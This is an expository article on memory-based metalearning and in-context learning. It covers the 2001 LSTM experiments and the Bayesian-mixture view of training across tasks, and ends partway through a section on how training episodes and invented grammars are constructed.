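# Metalearning by gradient descent: training networks to learn new tasks from context

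## What metalearning is and where it came from

Metalearning, or "learning to learn", means training a machine-learning system on many different tasks so that it can then learn a new task from a handful of examples. Ordinary training fits a system to one task, such as telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and a new task needs a new round of training. In the memory-based form of metalearning, the system is a neural network that takes in the examples of a new task one after another. The network's weights don't change while this happens, so everything it has learned about the new task is stored in its temporary memory.

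A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent sets the weights by repeatedly calculating how the loss (a measure of error) would change if each weight changed slightly, then shifting every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes for a particular input. Most are discarded when the next input arrives, unless the architecture carries them forward.

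A recurrent network handles a sequence one item at a time and passes a vector of activations from each step to the next. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, write the simplest version as $s_t = \sigma(W^R s_{t-1} + W^I x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current input, $s_t$ is the vector passed along, $\sigma$ is a squashing function, and $W^R$ and $W^I$ are weights. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, instead keeps a record of every earlier item and averages those records, weighted by how well each matches the current item. In both cases, the network's state is whatever it keeps from earlier in the sequence and can still use.

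### Two loops

Suppose a network receives two points from an unknown straight line, where input 1 gives output 5 and input 2 gives output 7. It then receives input 3 alone and must predict the output, which is 9. The next sequence comes from a different line. Input 1 again gives 5, but input 2 gives 4, so the correct output for input 3 is 3. No single output for input 3 is correct in both sequences, so the network has to use the earlier points to reduce its error.

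Each such sequence, built from one line, is called an episode. The solved points are the context examples, the unanswered input is the query, and the probability distribution the lines are drawn from is the task distribution.

Learning happens here at two speeds. In the outer loop, gradient descent slowly changes the weights over many episodes and many lines, until they hold a procedure for learning lines. In the inner loop, the weights stay fixed while the activations accumulate information about the line in the current episode, and the predictions improve. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on how networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, points out that the inner procedure can differ from the gradient descent that produced it in its learning rate, way of updating and built-in preferences.

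The network needs to receive correct outputs as well as inputs, because the inputs alone don't indicate which line it should predict. Irie and Gershman distinguish two ways of supplying these outputs. With delayed feedback, the network receives a new input at each step, along with the correct output for the previous input, and makes a prediction every time. With synchronous feedback, the network first receives complete pairs, as in the example above, and then a query with a special marker in place of the output. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, found the synchronous format more stable in their image-classification experiments, though they limit that finding to their own settings.

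### The training procedure

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out a general recipe that covers most memory-based metalearning on prediction tasks:

1. Reset the memory to a fixed starting state $m_0$.
2. Sample a task $\theta$ from the task distribution $P(\theta)$.
3. Generate a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ from that task, one item at a time.
4. Before each item arrives, have the network predict it from the previous item and the memory, $(\pi_t, m_t) = f(x_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$. Here $\pi_t$ is a probability for every possible next item. Add the loss $-\log \pi_t(x_t)$ to a running total.
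5. After a batch of $N$ such sequences, take one gradient step on the summed loss, and start again.

The total that gradient descent lowers is therefore

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_t^{(n)}\big(x_t^{(n)}\big).$$

The network never receives $\theta$, which identifies the task, so it has to work from the sequence. Because the loss sums over positions, a network that needs fifty examples to find the line is penalised for fifty bad predictions. The loss therefore favours learning algorithms that are fast as well as accurate in the end. The reset in step 1 keeps information about one task from carrying over to the next.

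At test time, the procedure is the same but omits step 5. The memory starts in its usual state, and the predictions improve as the network reads a sequence from a new task. Clearing the memory erases what the network learned about that task but not its ability to learn another.

### Fixed-weight networks

The idea that a network could learn without changing its weights came before any practical way to produce such a network. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that recurrent networks with constant weights can approximate weight-changing learning algorithms, including most of those then in use. To demonstrate this, they converted a network that learned by backpropagation (the standard method for computing gradients) into a fixed-weight one.

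Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, illustrate such a conversion on a single connection. The connection has a weight, and a learning rule computes the new weight from the input, the output, the error and the old weight. This rule is a function, so a second network can approximate it. The second network must be recurrent because the old weight now has to circulate as a signal in a loop. A unit that multiplies the input by this signal then replaces the original connection. The original weight has become an activation, and the actual weights of the enlarged network encode the rule for updating it. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, turned the same idea into a method for designing networks that can learn any function from a possibly very large set.

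All of this work starts from an existing learning algorithm. To find new ones, other researchers had evolved networks with genetic algorithms, which become intractable for large networks. In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell replaced evolution with gradient descent, in work that Irie and Gershman treat as the seminal case. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell wrote a companion paper. They reasoned that any recurrent network already contains a learning algorithm of sorts, and that with random weights it is "simply a very inefficient learning machine". Because the network's error varies continuously with its weights, ordinary gradient descent can improve the algorithm. Only the training data differ, coming from many functions instead of one.

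### The 2001 experiments

The companion paper used delayed feedback. At each step, the network received two arguments of a function and the correct output for the previous step's arguments, and had to produce the output for the current ones. The current step's correct output was used only to compute the loss.

Younger and colleagues tried three families of functions. The smallest consisted of the 16 Boolean functions of two arguments, such as AND, OR and XOR. The semi-linear family contained every function that a single neuron with two inputs and one bias can compute with weights between −1 and 1, so three numbers specify each function. The quadratic family consisted of functions of the form $y = ax_1^2 + bx_2^2 + cx_1x_2 + dx_1 + ex_2 + f$, with all six coefficients between −1 and 1 and the output rescaled.

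They tested several recurrent architectures, each with its own version of backpropagation. Only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with special memory cells, succeeded on all three families of functions. It had six memory cells and six ordinary neurons for the Boolean and semi-linear functions, but needed twelve memory cells, six ordinary neurons and a second layer of forty more for the quadratics.

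| Family | Examples per function in training | Passes through the training data | Mean squared error on test data | Steps to learn a new function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 256 | 800 | 0.0058 | 10 |
| Semi-linear | 64 | 10,000 | 0.0008 | 10 |
| Semi-linear | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.0025 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 100 | 25,000 | 0.00068 | 35 |

(For the quadratics, the paper's abstract gives 30 examples instead of 35.)

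The outer loop used about 20 million training vectors, at 25,600 per pass through the Boolean data, to produce a network that then learned a function in ten steps. Ten is close to the minimum, because a Boolean function of two arguments has four possible inputs and random draws take 8.3 steps on average to show all four. The quadratic result is much further from its limit, since six well-chosen exact points are enough to determine a quadratic's six coefficients.

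In the two semi-linear rows, the network trained on longer sequences surprisingly learned more slowly, probably because the loss is summed over the sequence. The first ten predictions make up about a sixth of a 64-step sequence but only a hundredth of a 1,000-step one, so slow learning has little effect on the total loss of the network trained on longer sequences.

Whether this counts as learning depends partly on what the networks stored in their memory cells. Younger and colleagues found that the Boolean network had encoded the 16 functions as a four-digit binary code, so it was identifying which of 16 familiar functions it faced. They acknowledge that such enumeration works only for small sets. The semi-linear network stored three continuous values, matching the three numbers that define a function in that family. The quadratic network also stored continuous values, along with a signal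 that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Younger and colleagues believe this signal, which nobody had programmed in, gave early errors more influence, much like a learning rate that starts large and is then reduced.

### Why the LSTM succeeded

Gradient descent on a recurrent network has to trace an error back through time to the earlier step that caused it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, explain why this tends to fail. Each step backwards multiplies the error signal by a connection weight and by the slope of the squashing function. The slope of the usual logistic function never exceeds 0.25, so the signal shrinks exponentially along any path whose weights are smaller than 4. With weights of 1, less than a millionth of the signal is left after ten steps. If the weight times the slope is greater than 1 at each step, the signal grows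 exponentially instead.

This makes metalearning nearly impossible. A data point that arrives at step 3 should still affect the prediction at step 90, and gradient descent can train the network to retain it only if the error signal from step 90 reaches back to step 3.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedy was a unit with no squashing in its loop and a connection to itself of exactly 1.0. The multiplying factor is then 1, and both the stored value and the error signal pass through any number of steps unchanged. On its own such a unit is hard to train, since the same incoming weight would have to let useful information in and keep irrelevant information out. So they added gates, which are activations that multiply what passes through them. The content $s$ of a memory cell follows

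$$s(t) = s(t-1) + y^{\text{in}}(t)\, g(\text{net}(t)),$$

where $\text{net}(t)$ is the cell's summed input, $g$ squashes it, and $y^{\text{in}}$ is the input gate. With the input gate near zero, the cell keeps its content whatever comes in. An output gate controls in the same way when the content affects the rest of the network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber report that LSTM can bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. The form now in common use adds another gate, which multiplies the old content $s(t-1)$ and so lets the network clear a cell.

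Younger and colleagues consider both the linear loop and the input gate necessary for metalearning. For the loop, they cite a derivation and earlier experiments. For the gate, they offer only the argument that the network must learn when to block new information, and they report no run with the gate alone removed. The form of the LSTM's update, "old content plus a gated correction", may also have helped, because it resembles a step of gradient descent, "old weight plus learning rate times correction". They had included the LSTM because a colleague noticed how similar it was to their hand-built fixed-weight networks.

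### Other methods called metalearning

"Metalearning" also covers methods in which the inner loop works quite differently. The best known is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML learns a set of starting weights $\theta$. Faced with a new task $i$, it takes one or a few ordinary gradient steps on that task's examples,

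$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(f_\theta),$$

and uses the adapted weights $\theta_i'$. The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted network on fresh examples from the same task and adjusts the starting point, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(f_{\theta_i'})$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. This requires a gradient through a gradient. The essential difference from the 2001 method is that MAML changes the weights at test time, by a rule its designers chose.

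Finn and colleagues reported that MAML beat recurrent metalearners on image classification from a few examples, and noted that a user can continue training with more gradient steps. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) argue that MAML learns only a starting point, while a sequence-processing network learns the whole learning process. They add that such a network often performs better than MAML if it is powerful enough, as a transformer is. Both claims can be true if MAML won the 2017 comparison mainly because the recurrent networks of the time were weak, rather than because learning in memory is a worse method.

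Another family of methods learns a measure of similarity. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) describes a network that classifies a new item by comparing it with a few labelled ones, giving the closest matches the most weight. The network in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) instead compares the item with the average of each class's examples, called a prototype. With a single example per class, the two methods are equivalent. The weights stay fixed at test time here too, but the designer supplies the inner procedure, a comparison with stored examples, and training shapes only the representation used for the comparison. This approach suits classification, but Finn and colleagues point out that it is hard to extend to problems such as learning from reward.

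### The name "in-context learning"

The current name for the inner loop, "in-context learning", comes from work on language models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could perform a task after seeing a few examples in its input text, with no change to its weights. They used the term for this process and kept "meta-learning" for the whole two-loop structure. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, who trace the method back to 1990, say it was "rebranded".

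Brown and colleagues deliberately defined their terms to apply whether a model learns a new task from scratch or only recognises one from its training. The Boolean network of 2001 was plainly recognising tasks from its training. The quadratic network could not have stored a code for every function, because the functions' six coefficients varied continuously, so it had to estimate something from the examples.

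## Why training across tasks produces a Bayesian predictor

Nobody programmed the strategies that the 2001 networks learned. For networks trained on the log loss, the best inner loop is Bayesian inference about the current task, with the task distribution as the prior (the probabilities of the tasks before any data arrive). Ortega and colleagues set out a fairly short argument for this in 2019, and Genewein, Li and colleagues restate it compactly in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025).

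### The mixture and the excess loss

A task $\theta$, drawn from $P(\theta)$, generates a sequence $x_{1:T}$ with probability $P(x_{1:T} \mid \theta)$. Because $\theta$ stays hidden from the network, the training sequences simply come from one distribution, the mixture over tasks:

$$\xi(x_{1:T}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, P(x_{1:T} \mid \theta).$$

If the tasks vary continuously, as lines and quadratics do, the sum becomes an integral.

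Multiplying the network's next-item probabilities along a sequence gives $\pi(x_{1:T})$, its probability for the whole sequence, so the summed loss is $-\log \pi(x_{1:T})$. With an endless supply of fresh episodes, the quantity to minimise is the average of this under $\xi$. Now suppose that $\xi$ itself made the predictions. The network's loss exceeds that of $\xi$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \pi(x_{1:T})] - \mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \xi(x_{1:T})] = \mathbb{E}_\xi\!\left[\log \frac{\xi(x_{1:T})}{\pi(x_{1:T})}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \pi).$$

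The last expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It can't be negative. With natural logarithms, $\log u \le u - 1$ for every positive $u$, and the two sides are equal only at $u = 1$. Setting $u = \pi/\xi$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \pi) \ge 1 - \mathbb{E}_\xi[\pi/\xi] \ge 0,$$

because $\mathbb{E}_\xi[\pi/\xi]$ adds up the network's probabilities for the sequences that $\xi$ can produce, and these total at most 1. The divergence is zero only if $\pi$ and $\xi$ agree on every sequence.

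So no predictor has a lower expected loss than the mixture, and a network's excess loss measures how far its predictions are from the mixture's. The mixture's loss is usually well above zero, since coin flips stay random even when the coin's bias is known.

### Where the posterior comes in

"Mixture" suggests a fixed average over tasks, which would be a poor predictor. To see why $\xi$ adapts, divide its probability for the sequence up to and including item $t$ by its probability for the sequence before item $t$:

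$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\sum_\theta P(\theta)\, P(x_{<t} \mid \theta)\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})}{\xi(x_{<t})} = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}).$$

The second step is Bayes' rule, $P(\theta \mid x_{<t}) = P(\theta) P(x_{<t} \mid \theta) / \xi(x_{<t})$, which gives the posterior, the probability of each task given the items so far. The next-step prediction is therefore an average of every task's prediction, weighted by the posterior. Each observed item shifts weight toward the tasks that made it more likely.

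The mixture also adapts quickly. It is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each task, so $\xi(x_{1:T}) \ge P(\theta) P(x_{1:T} \mid \theta)$ for every task $\theta$. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the task by at most $\log (1/P(\theta))$, however long the sequence. For 16 equally likely tasks, the excess is at most 4 bits, which is the loss from four fifty-fifty guesses.

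Training with squared error gives much the same result. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use the fact that the best prediction under squared loss is the posterior mean, which is the average of the tasks' outputs weighted by the posterior. A network's error then splits exactly into two parts. The first is the "Bayes gap", the squared distance between the network's prediction and the posterior mean, and it is the only part that training can shrink. The second is the posterior variance, the uncertainty that remains because the examples don't fully determine the function.

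### Two sets of coins

Let each task be a coin with a fixed probability of heads, its bias, and each episode a series of flips. Suppose first that training used coins of every bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. After $h$ heads and $k$ tails, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^k\, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^h (1-\theta)^k\, d\theta} = \frac{h+1}{h+k+2}.$$

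Three heads and one tail therefore give $(3+1)/(4+2) = 0.667$, rather than the raw frequency of 0.75. The uniform prior has the same effect as one extra head and one extra tail.

Now suppose training used only two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, equally often. The 0.8 coin produces three heads and then a tail with probability $0.8^3 \times 0.2 = 0.1024$, and the 0.2 coin does so with probability $0.2^3 \times 0.8 = 0.0064$. The odds are 16 to 1 in favor of the 0.8 coin, so the predicted probability of heads is $\frac{16}{17} \times 0.8 + \frac{1}{17} \times 0.2 \approx 0.765$. The flips are the same as before, so the prediction differs only because the training tasks are different.

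The two predictors differ far more on a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the odds after $h$ heads and $k$ tails are $4^{h-k}$.

| Flips so far | Trained on every bias | Trained on 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.667 | 0.765 |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 52 heads, 48 tails | 0.520 | 0.798 |
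| 48 heads, 52 tails | 0.480 | 0.202 |

With a fair coin, the lead of heads over tails is a random walk, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of flips. After 100 flips, the probability of an exact tie is only about 8%, and the probability of a lead of four or more, either way, is about 76%. With a lead that large, the second predictor's output is within 0.003 of either 0.8 or 0.2. It swings between these values when the lead switches between heads and tails, and it never settles on 0.5, even with more data, because no training coin had that bias. No predictor does better on average when those two coins are the only possibilities, so this isn't a training failure.

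### What "amortised" means

A network trained this way performs amortised inference, meaning that the computation is done once, during training, and each later prediction takes only a pass through the network. The weighting comes from how the samples are generated, as counting them shows, rather than from any training step that applies Bayes' rule.

If we draw 10,000 training sequences from each of the two coins, about 1,024 from the 0.8 coin and 64 from the 0.2 coin will begin with three heads and a tail. Of these 1,088 sequences, about 832, or 76.5%, continue with heads. A network that merely matches this frequency outputs 0.765, which is the Bayesian answer. Ortega and colleagues call such samples "Bayes-filtered", and describe metalearning as turning a hard inference problem into a regression problem. This is useful in practice because, for many task distributions, we can generate samples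 easily but can't compute the posterior.

Counting only works for short histories. There are about a million possible sequences of 20 flips and more than $10^{77}$ of 256 flips, so a network has to respond well to histories that weren't in its training data.

The network doesn't need to store the whole history to make these predictions. It only needs a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the past that allows predictions as good as the full history would. For coins of every bias, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, and for the two-coin set, the difference between them is enough. A well-trained network should therefore keep something equivalent to these numbers in its state.

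*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) proved that some memory is necessary. A model whose predictions ignore earlier items can't in general approach the mixture, whatever the model's size, because the posterior weights depend on those items. The same argument applies to models that use only a fixed number of recent items, though they can come close if that number is large.

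### What the derivation assumes

The result describes the best possible predictor, and a real network matches it only under three conditions:

- **Capacity:** some setting of the weights has to reproduce the mixture's predictions.
- **Convergence:** gradient descent has to find that setting.
- **Matching tasks:** the test tasks have to come from the training distribution. The fair coin shows what can happen otherwise, even to a perfect predictor.

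The derivation also averages over unlimited fresh episodes. With finitely many training tasks, the ideal predictor is a mixture over only those tasks, and real networks can depart from it.

Wakayama and Suzuki relax part of this for a simplified transformer, one whose attention averages all the examples equally. Suppose that it trains on $N$ sequences of $p$ examples each. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they show that its expected Bayes gap is at most

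$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

where $m$ is the number of features the network learns, $d$ is the dimension of one example with its answer, and $\alpha$ describes how smooth the ideal predictor is. The first term falls as the network grows. Longer sequences shrink the second term but leave $1/N$ untouched, so in this bound extra examples per task can't fully replace extra tasks. Finite capacity and finite data are both accounted for here. Convergence isn't, because the theorem concerns the network with the lowest training loss, whether or not gradient descent can find it.

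### Tests against exact solutions

The cleanest tests of whether ordinary training gets near the ideal use tasks simple enough to solve exactly. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and on four tasks with rewards, where the ideal is Bayes-optimal action. The prediction tasks involved coins, three-sided dice, exponentially distributed numbers, and normally distributed numbers with an unknown mean, under various priors. Every episode lasted 20 steps. For each task, they trained ten networks and measured the KL divergence between the exact and learned predictions, summed over the episode and averaged over 500 episodes. They describe the trained networks' behaviour as "virtually indistinguishable" from the ideal.

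Mikulik and colleagues also examined the LSTM's state, a list of 64 numbers in the prediction tasks. They trained a small separate network to translate that state into the exact predictor's sufficient statistics, and another to do the reverse. Predictions calculated from the translated statistics closely matched the LSTM's own, so its state contained the equivalent of those statistics. Translating the statistics into LSTM states sometimes gave noticeably wrong outputs. They suspect that the LSTM keeps more information than the predictions require. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts but may leave the LSTM in different states.

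Some of the evidence about states is weaker than it looks. In the prediction tasks, the few main directions of variation used in the comparison captured 88–97% of the variance in the trained LSTMs' states, but 93–98% in untrained ones. Even a random recurrent network tends to send different histories to different states. The agreement in predictions is therefore stronger evidence.

Coins with one fixed bias are an easy case. In the 2023 study, Genewein and colleagues used sequences of 256 flips in which the coin changed at unannounced moments, so a good predictor had to infer both the current bias and when the coin last changed. Exact solutions exist for some distributions of switches. One, partition tree weighting, assumes that a switch occurs halfway through the sequence with probability ½, then halfway through each half with probability ½, and so on. Another, which Genewein and colleagues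 call LIN, averages over every way of dividing the sequence, with a different prior.

They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added memory stack, and transformers, each from ten random starting points, and tested them on 10,000 sequences. On LIN data, every run matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly. On partition-tree data, the best run of each architecture was near-optimal, except for the plain recurrent network, which had a slightly larger error. Some architectures also trained less reliably than others. A later review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), puts the gap at around $10^{-2}$ nats over a whole sequence, where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. This is tiny compared with the loss from a single fifty-fifty guess, which is 0.69 nats.

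The networks had learned the particular prior as well as a general ability to detect switches. Networks trained on LIN data and then tested on segments of uniformly random length performed very much like the exact LIN algorithm, which isn't optimal for such data.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on much broader families of tasks in *Learning Universal Predictors*. In one family, the probability of the next bit depended on a varying number of preceding bits. The exact solution is an algorithm called context tree weighting. On sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer matched this algorithm and the largest LSTM came close. Smaller models did worse, which is consistent with the capacity condition.

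Grau-Moya and colleagues' most ambitious family of tasks consisted of the outputs of random short programs on a simple general-purpose computer, each run for up to 1,000 steps and producing up to 256 symbols. The ideal predictor for these outputs is close to Solomonoff induction, which averages over all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. Nobody can compute its loss, so they used an upper bound. The mixture gives an output at least as much probability as the prior gives to any single program that produces it, so the prior probability of the program that generated the data provides this bound. All the networks had a loss below it. That is a real achievement, since they never saw the programs, but the ideal loss could be far lower, and the size of the remaining gap is unknown. Genewein and colleagues cite this work in 2025 as verifying Bayes-optimality for short programs too, which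 goes further than the comparison allows, because the exact solution was for the bit-sequence experiment.

### Do real networks reach the ideal?

All these tests used small artificial sources, because larger ones have no exact solution to compare against. The results therefore leave room to doubt that the theory describes a large language model. Genewein and colleagues raise this concern in the 2025 paper, noting that limited capacity, limited data, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar inputs may all keep a model away from the Bayesian solution. They argue that models will get closer to that solution as they improve, so the mechanism is important to understand even if no current model has reached it.

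If we measure closeness to the Bayesian mixture by KL divergence, a model with lower expected loss on the same distribution must be closer to it, because a model's excess loss is its KL divergence from the mixture. This does not show how close today's models are.

Falck, Wang and Holmes tested language models more directly in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) and found that the models systematically violated the martingale property, which a Bayesian predictor must satisfy if the order of the data doesn't matter. The property requires the current prediction to equal the average of the possible next predictions, weighted by the probability the predictor assigns to each outcome. The first coin predictor satisfies it. After three heads and one tail, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7, and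 the weighted average, $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{5}{7} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{4}{7}$, is again 2/3.

In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues answer that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, so the violations reflect the gap between finite models and the ideal. This answer is consistent with the derivation, but it makes the theory hard to refute at this scale, since any deviation can be attributed to the gap unless someone measures the gap independently.

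Even a small gap can add a large error on tasks with low prior probability. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose KL divergence from the mixture is at most $\eta$ bits. They measure its error by summing the squared differences between its predicted probabilities and the true ones over a whole sequence. Averaged over the training distribution, the approximation adds at most $0.69\,\eta$ to this error, but for an individual task with prior probability $w$, it can add error of order $\eta/w$.

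Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 bits and a task's share of the training distribution, $w$, is one millionth. The exact mixture's total error on that task is of order $\log_2(1/w)$, or about 20 bits, while the approximation can add on the order of 10,000 bits if the sequence is long enough. In Li and Teng's construction, the predictor follows the mixture except after an opening that almost only the rare task produces, when it guesses uniformly for a long stretch. Few training sequences reach that point, so the average loss hardly changes.

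Their theorem also covers milder mismatches between training and test. If no task is more than $C$ times as likely at test time as in training, the average extra error relative to an ideal predictor for the test distribution is of order $\log C + C\eta$. A model can therefore be very nearly Bayesian on average and still do badly on tasks that were rare in training.

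## How the training tasks are built

In the coin examples, the ideal prediction depended on which coins appeared in training, and the same is true for any network trained this way. Whoever builds the training tasks therefore chooses the prior, usually by writing a program that generates episodes rather than a formula for the prior. The format of the episodes also affects whether the network has to learn from the context or can reduce the loss by storing answers in its weights.

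### An image episode, item by item

Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, built episodes from Omniglot, a collection of more than 1,600 handwritten characters with only a few drawings of each. They used 1,200 characters for training and kept the other 423 for testing. A five-class episode takes five steps to build and score:

1. Choose five training characters at random.
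2. Assign the labels 1 to 5 to them at random, for this episode only.
3. Put 50 images of these characters in random order.
4. Show the network each image together with the correct label of the previous image. The first image comes with an empty label.
5. After each image, add $-\log p$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label.

Suppose that character A has label 3 in this episode, B has label 1 and C has label 5. The episode might begin like this:

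| Step | Image | Label supplied | Correct answer | Ideal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 3 | 1/5 for each label |
| 2 | B | 3 (for A) | 1 | 1/4 each for 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
| 3 | A, another drawing | 1 (for B) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | C | 3 (for A) | 5 | 1/3 each for 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | B, another drawing | 5 (for C) | 1 | 1 |

The ideal learner here recognises a character from a single earlier drawing and keeps track of the unused labels. It guesses only when a character first appears, so its total loss is $\log 5 + \log 4 + \log 3 + \log 2 + \log 1 = \log 120$, or about 4.8 nats. A network that ignores the context and always gives each label probability 1/5 loses $50 \log 5$, or about 80 nats. Nearly all of the difference comes from linking images to labels within the episode.

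A learner can beat chance on its first guess for each new character by ruling out labels already used for other characters, until only one label is left for the fifth. An ideal learner gets 46% of these first guesses right on average. The network built by Santoro and colleagues got 36% right, compared with 20% for random guessing. They suggest that when an image matched nothing in its memory, the network shifted probability toward labels it had not yet stored.

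The offset in step 4 prevents the network from simply copying labels. If each label arrived with its own image, the network could reach zero loss by passing the label straight to the output, without learning to match images to labels. With the offset, it has to keep the image in memory until the label arrives, then store the two together. Random order prevents the network from relying on repeating the latest label, which would nearly always be correct if all the drawings of one character came in a row.

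Santoro and colleagues cleared the network's external memory between episodes. Without this step, training on five-class episodes was much slower, as one would expect if old image-label pairs interfere with new ones. With ten classes and 75 images per episode, though, the network reached comparable accuracy without clearing, and they did not explain why.

### Why the labels change between episodes

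If character A had label 3 in every episode, gradient descent could store that fact in the weights, as in ordinary image classification. The network would then label A correctly on its first appearance, without using the context, but would fail on the 423 test characters, whose labels it had never been trained on. Random relabelling in each episode prevents the network from memorizing labels, because an image alone gives no information about its label. The weights can still store what makes two drawings the same character, which is useful in every episode.

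Shuffling works less well if there are few possible assignments. *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (Lake, 2019) used SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions such as WALK WALK. In each training episode, Lake randomly reassigned the meanings of "jump", "run", "walk" and "look", so "jump" might mean LOOK. Four words can be matched to four actions in 24 ways, and he reserved the usual one for the test, leaving 23 for training.

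In the test, the network received the four words with their usual meanings, then had to interpret longer commands containing "jump". It got 99.95% of them right. A similar network without the memory, trained in the ordinary way with "jump" shown only by itself, got 0.03%.

However, the first result depended on an extra loss term that rewarded the network for reproducing the examples it had just stored. Without that term, accuracy fell to 5.43%. The network typically learned words with constant meanings, such as "twice", but not the four words whose meanings changed. Lake then drew each episode's four words and four actions from pools of 24, and the network reached 99.48% accuracy without the extra term. He explains that with so many possible meanings, the network can't reduce its loss much unless it uses the memory.

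### Three sources of tasks

The simplest way to get many tasks is to resample a labelled dataset. Irie and colleagues give the general recipe for a dataset with $C$ classes: choose $N$ of them at random, relabel them from 1 to $N$, draw $K$ examples of each and shuffle the examples. With 1,200 characters and five labels, this gives about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ different tasks. But the tasks are all very similar, since each involves telling handwritten characters apart. Nothing in them trains a network to classify photographs or medical records.

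Transforming the dataset adds more variety. Santoro and colleagues rotated characters by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treated the results as new classes. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, went much further. They started from MNIST, a set of images of the ten handwritten digits, and defined task $k$ as

$$D^{(k)} = \{(A^{(k)} x_i,\; \rho^{(k)}(y_i))\},$$

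where $x_i$ is an image written as a list of $N_x$ pixel values and $y_i$ is its label. $A^{(k)}$ is a square matrix of random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/N_x$, and $\rho^{(k)}$ is a random reordering of the ten labels. Both stay fixed within a task.

Multiplying by $A$ makes each image look like noise, because every new value mixes all the old pixels. But the squared distance between two images stays the same on average, so similar drawings remain fairly similar. The network can't recognize a 7 by its shape, so it has to use something closer to the general rule that similar inputs tend to have the same label.

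This rule also works on other data. Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on such tasks, of which it needed thousands. They then gave it 99 labelled examples from a new task and asked it to label the hundredth. It was right 73.7% of the time on new digit tasks and 62.2% on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images it had not trained on. Ordinary gradient descent on the same examples, one at a time, reached 70.3% and 50.8%.

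On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the transformer's accuracy was only 19.4%, where chance is 10%. Part of the reason is that the method doesn't use knowledge of how images are organised. Santoro and colleagues' network did use it and was over 80% correct the second time a character appeared, although choosing among five characters is also easier.

The remaining option is to generate tasks with a program, as Younger and colleagues did with random quadratics. A program can produce unlimited tasks, and its designer can add any feature that the network should learn to handle. But Kirsch and colleagues point out that it is difficult to make tasks that are both diverse and structured like real ones.

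### Invented grammars

Lake and Baroni (2023) generated small artificial languages for *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. In the one they used for testing, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Three other words act as functions. "Fep" repeats the preceding word's circle three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" alternates its neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. The last two can be combined, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green.

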